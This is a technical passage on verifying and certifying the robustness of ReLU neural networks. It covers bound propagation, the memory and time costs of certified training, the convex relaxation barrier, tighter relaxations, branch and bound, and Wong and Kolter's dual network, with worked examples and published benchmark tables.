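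The same problem arises outside robustness research, when engineers replace a slow simulation with a trained ReLU network and then search for the input that gives the best output. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) note in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that tightening bounds with linear programs scales badly with the network's depth and size. They timed exact searches with a commercial solver on networks with only two inputs. From about 50,000 parameters upwards, more and more of the unpruned networks reached the two-hour limit. Deep, narrow networks took much longer than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters.

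These searches cover the whole input range rather than a small ball, which probably leaves more neurons unstable than certification does. Lastruccio and colleagues also found that pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons, made the searches 10 to 10,000 times faster. Part of the gain came from narrower pre-activation bounds, since setting a weight to zero cannot widen an interval.

### Memory and convolutions

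A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so it can have far more neurons than weights. For example, a layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels at a resolution of 32 by 32 has 65,536 neurons but only 36,864 filter weights. Stored as four-byte numbers, the neurons' values take 0.26 MB per image, and interval bounds take twice that.

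Linear bounds need much more memory. For a layer of about 65,500 neurons, writing each neuron as a linear function of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image takes 201 million coefficients, or about 0.8 GB per image. Storing separate lower and upper bounds doubles this to 1.6 GB. Backward substitution can produce even larger matrices because it expresses one hidden layer in terms of another. A full matrix between two layers of this size has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 GB.

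Most of those entries are zero, since a neuron depends only on a small window of the layer before. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, give a formula for how the window grows during backward substitution. If a window is w positions wide in one layer, its width one layer further back is

(w − 1)·s + f,

where f is the width of the filter and s is its stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. With f = 3 and s = 1, the windows are 3, 5, 7 and so on positions wide.

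One layer back, each neuron therefore has 3·3·64 = 576 possibly non-zero coefficients instead of 65,536, and the matrix shrinks from 17 GB to 0.15 GB. The computation time falls by an even larger factor, since carrying these coefficients back through one more convolution of the same kind takes 22 billion multiplications for the whole layer, compared with 281 trillion for full matrices. That is still 576 times as many as in a forward pass through the layer.

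This advantage gradually disappears with depth. Five layers back, the window is 11 positions wide and the matrix takes 2 GB. Sixteen layers back, the window is 33 positions wide, which is wider than the image, so a neuron near the centre depends on every position. Larger strides widen the window faster.

The zeros are also hard to exploit on a GPU. Zhang and colleagues explain that GPUs had no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutional layers as matrices. Existing programs either expanded the filters into full matrices or stored them in sparse form, and both used the hardware poorly. CROWN-IBP avoids the problem because it starts from the few rows that describe the margins. It can treat each row as an image and apply a transposed convolution, a standard GPU operation.

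### What GPU implementations can bound

Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly, a program that computes DeepPoly's bounds on a GPU. It packs each neuron's window of coefficients into a small dense block, which suits the GPU. It processes a layer in pieces when the matrix does not fit in memory. It also accounts for rounding errors, which doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations.

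GPUPoly saves further work by computing interval bounds first. If these show that a neuron is stable, the program skips backward substitution for it, because tighter bounds would not help. The program also checks the remaining neurons periodically during the substitution and drops any it finds to be stable. These shortcuts help only if many neurons are stable.

Müller and colleagues measured the following times on one GPU with 16 GB of memory. ResNets are networks with added connections that skip layers, and DiffAI is an early method of certified training. The "certified" column counts only images that the network classified correctly.

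| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Certified | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | standard | 8/255 | 7,291 of 9,844 | 9 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | standard | 8/255 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 311,000 | on PGD attacks | 1/500 | 651 of 768 | 11.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | on PGD attacks | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
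| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 17 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 35 ms |

The two ResNet18 rows, which share an architecture, show how much the training method matters. The network trained on PGD attacks took more than 20,000 times as long per image, even though its radius was about sixteen times smaller. At 397 seconds each, its 823 correctly classified images would take nearly four days. The 35 milliseconds for almost a million neurons therefore depend on DiffAI having made most neurons stable. This lowered accuracy, and the ResNet34 classified only 356 of the 1,000 test images correctly. The median also doesn't reflect the few images on the certified networks that took orders of magnitude longer than the rest.

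Among the networks trained on PGD attacks, ResNet18 took 34 times as long as ResNetTiny, with 1.8 times as many neurons and 18 layers instead of 12. The count for fully connected networks implies a much smaller increase. Wider windows in the deeper network and the need to process large matrices in pieces may account for some of the difference. Two networks are too few to establish a trend.

Müller and colleagues found that GPUPoly was at least 190 times as fast as the earlier CPU version of DeepPoly on every network they compared. Full CROWN, implemented with a general deep-learning library, ran out of GPU memory on most of the networks they tested. CROWN-IBP fit in memory and took 0.13 milliseconds per image on the fully connected MNIST network, about one-seventieth of GPUPoly's time. But it certified none of the 9,844 images, because the intervals made its bounds too loose.

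### Why training multiplies the cost

Certified training recomputes the bounds every time it updates the weights. On CIFAR-10, training for 100 epochs, or passes over the 50,000 training images, requires five million sets of bounds, while certifying the 10,000 test images once requires 10,000.

Batching images helps less than in ordinary training. All images in a batch share the same weights, so a forward pass can handle them together in one matrix product per layer. But linear bounds require separate coefficient matrices for each image, because each image has its own l and u and therefore its own lines.

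Training also needs more memory than a single check. A verifier can discard each coefficient matrix as soon as it has computed the next one, but training needs the bound's gradient with respect to the weights, and computing it usually means keeping all intermediate results. For the network with L = 10 and n = 1,000, the 45 matrix products produce about 180 MB of coefficients per image, or 18 GB for a batch of 100. Ordinary training stores about 40 kB of neuron values per image.

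The number of classes adds another factor, because each rival class has its own margin. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that time grows in proportion to the number of classes when training uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the margins. They remove this factor with loss fusion, which bounds the training loss directly instead of each margin.

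Gowal and colleagues timed four kinds of training on the same small convolutional MNIST network and GPU. The slowest was a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, which uses random projections to reduce computation.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Wong and colleagues, 50 random projections | about 120 | 80 |

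The order of the first three rows follows from the number of passes each method needs. IBP training adds two passes for the bounds to the ordinary one, while each PGD step needs its own full forward and backward pass, so certified training with intervals is faster than adversarial training. At these speeds, 100 epochs take about six minutes with IBP and more than three hours with the projection method. Wong and Kolter reported that 100 epochs of their original method took about five hours on a similar network and a different GPU, which they said was two to three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training.

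CROWN-IBP's time and memory use falls between these extremes. On a small four-layer MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found that the projection method took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory. They add that the gap widens on larger networks.

Xu and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to train larger architectures with auto_LiRPA, their library for computing linear bounds automatically on almost any network. The table gives the time per epoch and the memory used on four GPUs, with batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet. The last column is for training with interval bounds on the hidden layers and linear bounds on the margins, without loss fusion.

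| Network and dataset | Standard | IBP | Intervals, then lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 15 s, 4.7 GB | 32 s, 11.3 GB | 133 s, 43.7 GB |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 19 s, 7.2 GB | 44 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory |
| Seven-layer convolutional, TinyImageNet | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory |
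| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory |

The seven-layer network needed 20.5 GB on CIFAR-10 and did not fit in memory on TinyImageNet, which has twenty times as many classes, even with less than half the batch size. With loss fusion, Xu and colleagues could train every network in the table using about three to five times the compute of standard training, and they also trained a WideResNet on the 1,000 classes of Downscaled ImageNet. All of these runs still used interval bounds for the hidden neurons. Linear bounds for every layer would again have required one backward pass per neuron.

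Computing requirements limited network size for methods that use linear bounds throughout. Gowal and colleagues could not run the projection method on anything larger than their medium network, which has 47,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. With IBP, they trained a network of 230,000 hidden units on the same data and one of 1.8 million on Downscaled ImageNet. IBP needs only a few times as much computing as ordinary training at any size, so computing requirements alone can't explain why certified networks have stayed small.

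## Why the bounds loosen with depth, and how tight a relaxation can be

Interval bounds take little computation on a network of any size, but they become looser with every layer. A short calculation gives the rate for a network with random weights.

### How fast intervals grow

Suppose every layer has n neurons and no biases, and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a common way to initialise a ReLU network because it keeps the values at about the same size from layer to layer.

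Let every input to a layer have an interval of half-width δ. A neuron's half-width before the ReLU is then the sum of |w|·δ over its n incoming weights. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average of |w| is √(2/n)·√(2/π) = 2/√(πn). Adding up n such terms gives an average half-width of

n · 2/√(πn) · δ = 2√(n/π) · δ.

The ReLU then cuts off the part of the interval below zero. Negating all of a neuron's weights mirrors its interval around zero, and the negated weights are equally likely, so the ReLU removes half the width on average. One layer therefore multiplies the average half-width by √(n/π). The half-widths differ between neurons after the first layer, but the same calculation applies to their average, so the factor compounds. For n = 100, the factor is about 5.6 per layer, or about 5,700 over five layers.

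A typical real perturbation stays roughly the same size from layer to layer. If a layer's n inputs each change by about δ and its weights have variance 2/n, the mean square of a neuron's change before the ReLU is n·(2/n)·δ² = 2δ². About half the neurons are on and pass the change forward, while the others output zero, so the mean square after the ReLU returns to δ². Positive and negative contributions to a neuron mostly cancel in a real perturbation, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values.

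A certificate has to cover the worst perturbation as well as typical ones, and the worst one can grow. For large n, each of these weight matrices lengthens a vector by a factor of at most about 2√2 ≈ 2.83, and the ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. A perturbation of ε in each of n inputs has length ε√n, so after five layers no neuron can change by more than about 2.83⁵·√n·ε ≈ 181√n·ε.

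| Width n | Interval growth per layer | Average half-width after five layers | Limit on any real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 5,700ε | 1,800ε |
| 400 | 11.3 | 183,000ε | 3,600ε |
| 1,600 | 22.6 | 5.9 million ε | 7,200ε |

Making the network four times as wide multiplies the interval by 32 but only doubles the limit on real changes. That limit is itself loose, so the table understates how loose the intervals are. Trained weights are not random, and an initialisation with smaller weights can prevent the growth at the start of training. But intervals still fail to account for cancellation in any network that relies on it, as happened in Wong and Kolter's small random network.

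### How linear bounds delay the growth

Linear bound propagation preserves cancellation because it writes each neuron as a function of the input. If the radius is small enough that every neuron is stable, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and backward substitution gives the exact linear function that the network computes in the ball.

In the second layer, each coefficient of this function is a sum of about n/2 products of two weights, one for each first-layer neuron that is on. Its variance is (n/2)·(2/n)·(2/n) = 2/n, the same as a single weight's. The same holds at every later layer, so the coefficients don't grow, and the half-width before the ReLU stays near 2√(n/π)·ε. For n = 100 this is about 11ε at any depth. Interval bounds also give 11ε in the first layer, but about 11,400ε in the fifth.

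The growth returns when neurons are unstable. With parallel lines, an unstable neuron's output equals the slope times its input plus an error between 0 and −ul/(u − l), where the upper limit is the vertical distance between the lines. The slope term still depends on the network's input and can cancel against other terms later. The relaxation keeps only the error's range, so the bound has to use the worst value for every unstable neuron at once.

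Wider pre-activation bounds increase both the number of these errors and their size. A neuron whose bounds have midpoint m and half-width w is unstable if m lies between −w and w. If the midpoints in a layer follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, 8% of the neurons are unstable at a half-width of 0.1σ, 38% at 0.5σ, and 95% at 2σ. When w is small compared with σ, the number of unstable neurons is roughly proportional to w and their error range averages about w/3, so doubling w makes the total error about four times as large.

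These errors widen the bounds of the next layer, which makes more neurons unstable there, so linear bounds can stay accurate for several layers at a small radius and then loosen quickly. Salman and colleagues describe the same recursion and expect it to be most problematic in very deep networks.

### A limit for all single-neuron methods

Choosing better lines reduces the error, but there is a limit. Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods shares the same best possible bound, and they call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

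The family includes methods that do not use the triangle relaxation explicitly. Some work with a dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each equation of the network and minimises the margin plus the violations weighted by these multipliers. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, because the network's actual values satisfy every equation and the added terms are then zero. Wong and Kolter take the dual of the triangle linear program. Other methods take the dual of the exact problem, with the real ReLUs in place, which might seem to give a better bound.

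The Lagrangian dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as the dual of the triangle relaxation. Once the multipliers are fixed, both problems split by neuron, and for each neuron we minimise a linear function of its input ẑ and output z. The exact problem restricts (ẑ, z) to the bent line of the ReLU, while the relaxation allows the whole triangle around it. A linear function on a triangle reaches its minimum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the bent line. The two minima are therefore equal for every choice of multipliers, and so are the best bounds.

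Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method can therefore do no better than the triangle linear program when that program uses the tightest pre-activation bounds that triangle relaxations allow. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows. It applies to the bound on a given network, while other theorems show limits on which functions a relaxation can analyse exactly, whatever network computes them.

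How much this limit matters in practice depends on the network. To measure it, Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 machines to solve about 100 million linear programs, which bounded hidden neurons as well as margins. Even with 22 CPU-years, they could search for the certified radius on only ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives average radii for some of their networks. "Fast bound" is Wong and Kolter's method, and "PGD" is the radius of the smallest successful attack.

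| Network | Training | Fast bound | Linear program | PGD | PGD ÷ linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | standard | 0.0142 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | standard | 0.0114 | 0.0142 | 0.0314 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | standard | 0.0126 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers | standard | 0.0061 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | on PGD attacks | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 1.9 |
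| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | on PGD attacks | 0.0194 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | on PGD attacks | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.0815 | 0.0853 | 0.1181 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.0683 | 0.0740 | 0.1039 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | standard | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |
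| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 2.0 |

The linear program certified radii 5 to 43% larger than the fast bound did, but the radii at which attacks succeeded were still much larger. On MNIST, the ratio in the last column was between about 1.5 and 5 for networks with standard or adversarial training, and about 1.5 or less for networks trained against Wong and Kolter's bound. On CIFAR-10, the average radii give ratios of 1.4 to 2.4, and training against the bound did not reliably reduce the ratio.

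In the rows for networks trained on PGD attacks, going from two layers of 100 neurons to nine lowered the certified radius from 0.044 to 0.025, while the smallest attack found grew from 0.081 to 0.095. The deeper network was probably at least as robust as the shallower one, but harder to certify, although PGD may also have missed more adversarial examples on it. Depth did not always loosen the bounds. The ratio of the smallest attack to the certified radius stayed at 1.4 for networks trained against Wong and Kolter's bound, and at about 1.65 for convolutional networks trained on PGD attacks when the number of convolutional layers rose from two to four.

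In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues separated the effect of loose bounds from that of weak attacks by running an exact solver for up to an hour per image on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Where the solver ran out of time on some images, the table gives a range for the exact worst-case error.

| Training | Radius | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Certified error, linear program | Certified error, fast bound |
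|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network, at least 27% of the test images were safe but the linear program could not certify them. Solving the program exactly instead of using the fast bound raised the certified share by less than 10 percentage points. The network has only 200 hidden neurons, so the looseness comes from the triangle relaxation and not from a lack of computing power.

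The network in the last row lost less than 3 points to the relaxation. Salman and colleagues therefore do not consider the barrier fatal to certified training, because training can produce networks on which an otherwise loose method is accurate.

### Joint constraints on several neurons

The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU as a function of a single number and describe its layer by a separate interval for each neuron. The earlier example with two inputs and two ReLUs shows how much precision this can lose. The ReLUs receive h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 1 − y₁ − y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are their outputs. The triangle relaxation certifies a radius of 1/3, while the true radius is 1/2.

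Separate intervals allow (h₁, h₂) to lie anywhere in a square with sides from −2ε to 2ε. But h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂ also stay between −2ε and 2ε, which restricts the pair to a diamond with corners (±2ε, 0) and (0, ±2ε). The ReLUs are linear on each quarter of this diamond. They send (2ε, 0) and (0, 2ε) to themselves and the other two corners to (0, 0), so the outputs fill the triangle between these three points. Its long side is the joint constraint

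y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε.

Adding this to the linear program gives a margin of at least 1 − 2ε and hence the exact radius.

The k-ReLU method does the same for groups of k neurons. It bounds sums and differences of their inputs, splits the resulting shape by on and off states, applies the ReLUs to each piece, and takes the smallest convex set that contains all the results. The amount of computation grows quickly with k, because there are 3ᵏ − 1 sums and differences to bound and up to 2ᵏ pieces. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, so the method also has to choose which groups to use. A successor, PRIMA, approximates the convex set instead of computing it exactly, so it can handle more and larger groups.

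### Tighter inequalities for one neuron

A relaxation can also reach the exact radius in the example without a joint constraint. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it treats each neuron's output as a function of all the neuron's inputs instead of a function of their weighted sum.

For the first neuron in the example, the upper side of the triangle is y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε. The new relaxation replaces it with two inequalities,

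y₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and y₁ ≤ x₂ + ε.

Both are valid because both inputs lie between −ε and ε. The triangle's inequality is their average, so it is weaker than the two together. At the input (ε, −ε), where h₁ = 0 and the real output is 0, the triangle allows an output of ε, while the second of the new inequalities allows only 0. The triangle's bound depends on the inputs only through h₁, so it is the same here as at (0, 0), where h₁ is also 0. For the other neuron, the same construction gives y₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding this to y₁ ≤ x₂ + ε gives the joint constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε, even though each inequality concerns only one neuron.

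In general, take a neuron with positive weights wᵢ, inputs xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, and output y. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the neuron's value before the ReLU when the inputs in I are at their lower bounds and all others are at their upper bounds. Each inequality has the form

y ≤ (sum over i in I of wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ)) + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ),

where ℓ(I) is at least 0 but adding one more input h to I would make it negative. For a negative weight, the two bounds swap roles. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ ẑ, these inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the neuron's behaviour on the box of inputs. In the worst case, the set's advantage over the triangle grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

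A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, too many to list. A verifier needs only those that the current solution violates, and it can find the most violated one quickly. It sorts the inputs by their fractional position between their bounds, then adds them to I in increasing order, stopping before the first input, h, that would make ℓ(I) negative.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, adds the most violated inequalities and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V uses a violated inequality as the neuron's upper line in backward substitution, so it needs no solver. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each verifier certified, compared with DeepPoly, the triangle linear program and kPoly, an implementation of k-ReLU. The last column gives the number of correctly classified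 images on which an attack failed.

| Network and radius | DeepPoly | Triangles | kPoly | FastC2V | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100, 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 441 | 279 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100, 0.026 | 182 | 223 | 369 | 269 | 384 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200, 0.015 | 292 | 344 | 574 | 477 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 506 | 392 | 528 | 911 |
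| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 347 | 274 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 736 | 691 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 399 | 390 | 398 | 482 |

Both kinds of constraint did much better than triangles on the fully connected networks, where OptC2V certified 1.7 to 2.1 times as many images. FastC2V also certified more images than the triangle program on every network except the large convolutional one, and in less time. On the 9 × 200 network, FastC2V took 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for the triangles, 58 minutes for OptC2V and 6 seconds for DeepPoly. Published average times for kPoly range from 40 seconds to 8 minutes, on different hardware.

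The gains were smaller on the last two networks, which had undergone certified and adversarial training, respectively, because the triangle relaxation already certified most of the images that survived the attack. On the 9 × 100 network, even OptC2V left undecided more than half of the images that survived the attack.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU by a quadratic equation:

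z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z(z − ẑ) = 0.

The last condition forces z to equal either 0 or ẑ. The method collects the products of all pairs of variables in a matrix P and treats each product as a separate variable, which makes all the constraints linear in the entries of P. For actual values of the neurons, P has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, computed from the entries of P, is never negative. Such a sum can include several neurons in the same layer, so the condition constrains them jointly.

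In the two-input example, the ReLU equations are y₁² = y₁h₁ and y₂² = y₂h₂. Adding them and rearranging gives

(y₁ + y₂ − x₁)² + (y₁ − y₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

The right-hand side is at most 2ε², and neither square can be negative, so y₁ + y₂ is at most x₁ + √2·ε, which is at most about 2.41ε. This is also the best bound that the semidefinite relaxation gives. It certifies a radius of 0.41, between the triangle relaxation's 0.33 and the true 0.5. But Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron, and recent semidefinite methods include the triangle inequalities as extra constraints.

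The main drawback is the size of P. For a network with 784 inputs and nine layers of 100 neurons, P has 1,685 rows and columns and about 1.4 million different entries. Solvers can replace it with smaller matrices, one for each pair of consecutive layers, but the computation remains slow. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, report times on a 64-core machine for adversarially trained networks. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at radius 0.015, an earlier layer-by-layer method certified 56 of 100 images and took 15 minutes per image. Their method certified 71 but took 84 minutes per image. On a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, their method was slower than the earlier one and certified fewer images, 25 of 96 against 41.

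Their method does save time when there are many classes. Earlier methods solve one semidefinite program per rival class, which took 20 to 26 hours for one image from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues reduced this to 35 minutes by adding variables that select the most dangerous rival, so that one program covers all of them. They also say that semidefinite relaxations, too, become looser as networks get deeper. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reduces the computation by imposing the semidefinite condition only on selected 2 × 2 blocks of the matrix, which gives up some of the links between neurons.

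### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies the same fast relaxation to smaller cases. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. Neither case needs a triangle relaxation for that neuron, and the bounds on later neurons may tighten. The method discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again.

In the two-input example at ε = 0.4, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin. Splitting the first neuron raises the bound to 0.2 when that neuron is off. When it is on, the bound stays at −0.2 because the second neuron is still relaxed to a triangle. Splitting the second neuron as well raises the bound to 0.2, whether that neuron is on or off. The margin is therefore positive in all three cases, which proves that the ball is safe.

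Using the split in the bound takes care, because linear bound propagation minimises over the whole ball, including inputs outside the case. The earlier one-input network has the margin max(0, h) − 0.625h + 0.1 at ε = 2, with h between −1 and 3. When its ReLU is off, h ≤ 0 and the margin is −0.625h + 0.1, but minimising this expression over the whole ball gives −1.775, at h = 3.

Beta-CROWN solves this problem by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for the split condition. In the off case, it minimises the margin plus βh. Since h is at most 0 there, the added term can only lower the margin, so the result is a valid lower bound for any such β. With β = 0.625, the terms in h cancel and the bound is 0.1, which is exact. In the on case, the method subtracts βh instead, and β = 0.375 again gives 0.1. Gradient steps can find good values of β and the slopes α together, so each case needs only bound propagation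 on a GPU, without a linear-programming solver.

Branch and bound is complete given enough time, but the number of cases can double with every split. If no case is resolved before 20 splits, there are about a million. A large network can have thousands of unstable neurons, so the search finishes in a reasonable time only if the initial bound is nearly good enough or a few neurons cause most of the looseness.

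### The networks that verifiers now attempt

Branch and bound dominates the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, where tools run on standard hardware with a time limit for each property. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank alpha-beta-CROWN first. It combines alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN with further linear constraints, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. The second- and third-place tools also use branch and bound. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs a PGD attack followed by CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting, came ninth of thirteen.

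The organisers set 3,618 properties, some for image classifiers and others for controllers, power systems and similar applications. The following benchmarks show the range of sizes, with time limits given as averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Image classification, fully connected | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 30 seconds |
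| CIFAR-100, convolutional with skip connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional with skip connections | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The competition posed networks of these sizes, but a network may be listed even if no tool settled all its properties. The parameter count also doesn't determine how hard a property is, since a small enough radius leaves few neurons unstable even in a very large network. VGGNet16 accounts for only 18 of the 3,618 properties.

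A time limit of minutes per image is reasonable for checking a finished network, but not for training one. FastC2V took 57 seconds per image on a network of 1,800 hidden neurons. Certified training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 needs five million sets of bounds, which would take about nine years to compute one after another at that speed.

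## Training against the dual of a linear program: Wong and Kolter

Certified training has to recompute a bound for every image at every update and differentiate it with respect to the weights. Wong and Kolter get such a bound from the dual of the triangle linear program. Any choice of the dual's multipliers gives a valid bound, so they can compute the multipliers with a formula instead of a solver.

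### Minimising an upper bound on the loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss, which is small when the true class scores well above the other classes. Robust training would ideally minimise the largest loss in the ball around each training image. Finding that maximum is as hard as exact verification, so practical methods replace it with something easier to compute.

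Adversarial training minimises the loss at a perturbed image found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the maximum loss over allowed perturbations, while certified training minimises an upper bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that minimising an upper bound is safer. Minimising a lower bound can lead to weights at which the attack merely fails to find the damaging inputs. A loose upper bound overstates the maximum loss, so training to reduce it can tighten the bound as well as improve the network.

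Wong and Kolter build their upper bound from the margins. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins over the rival classes:

loss = log(1 + sum over rivals of e^(−margin)).

The loss rises when any margin falls, so replacing every margin with a lower bound that holds throughout the ball gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter call this upper bound the robust loss. Suppose an image has two rival classes, with margins of 4 and 2, which give an ordinary loss of 0.14. If the lower bounds on these margins are 2 and −0.5, the robust loss is 1.02. A robust loss below log 2, about 0.69, proves that the image is safe, because a single lower bound of zero or less would make the robust loss at least log 2.

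The robust loss can be higher than the true worst-case loss even if each margin bound is exact. It combines the worst-case margins for every rival class, and these may occur at different inputs.

### The dual network

Let c be the vector that picks out the margin from the final scores, with 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The margin is then c·ẑₖ, where ẑₖ holds the scores. For each linear layer, the dual adds the term

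νᵢ₊₁·(ẑᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢzᵢ − bᵢ),

where νᵢ₊₁ is a vector of multipliers. The bound is the minimum of the whole sum over the ball and the triangles, with the layers no longer tied together.

This minimisation splits into small pieces. The scores appear only in (c + νₖ)·ẑₖ, which has no lower limit unless νₖ = −c, and this fixes the last vector of multipliers. A hidden neuron appears only in νẑ − ν̂z, where ν is its own multiplier and ν̂ is its entry in Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁, the next layer's multipliers carried back through the transposed weights. For an unstable neuron, the minimum over the triangle lies at a corner, so it is the smallest of three numbers:

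0 at (0, 0),  νl at (l, 0),  u(ν − ν̂) at (u, u).

If ν̂ is positive, the smallest of the three numbers is largest at ν = uν̂/(u − l), where the second and third are equal. If ν̂ is negative, any ν between ν̂ and 0 makes all three numbers at least zero. The rules for all neurons are as follows.

| Neuron | Multiplier ν | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | ν̂ | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 |
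| Unstable, ν̂ > 0 | uν̂/(u − l) | lν, which is negative |
| Unstable, ν̂ ≤ 0 | αν̂, with α between 0 and 1 | 0 |

Computing the multipliers from the last layer to the first resembles backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient. Backpropagation also multiplies by the transposed weights at each linear layer, and by 1 or 0 at each ReLU. Wong and Kolter call the new calculation the dual network. Adding the biases and the minimum over the ball gives the bound

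J = −(sum of νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ) − ν̂₁·x − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + (sum over unstable neurons of l·max(0, ν)),

where ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the l1 norm of ν̂₁.

Consider again the network with two inputs and two ReLUs. Its margin is 1 − y₁ − y₂, so the calculation starts with the multiplier −1. Multiplying this by the output weights, −1 and −1, gives ν̂ = 1 for both hidden neurons. Both have l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so ν = 1/2 for each. Multiplying these back through the first layer's weights gives ν̂₁ = (1, 0) at the input. The output bias contributes 1 to the bound, the ball contributes −ε, and the two unstable neurons together contribute −2ε. The total is 1 − 3ε, the same bound as backward substitution gives.

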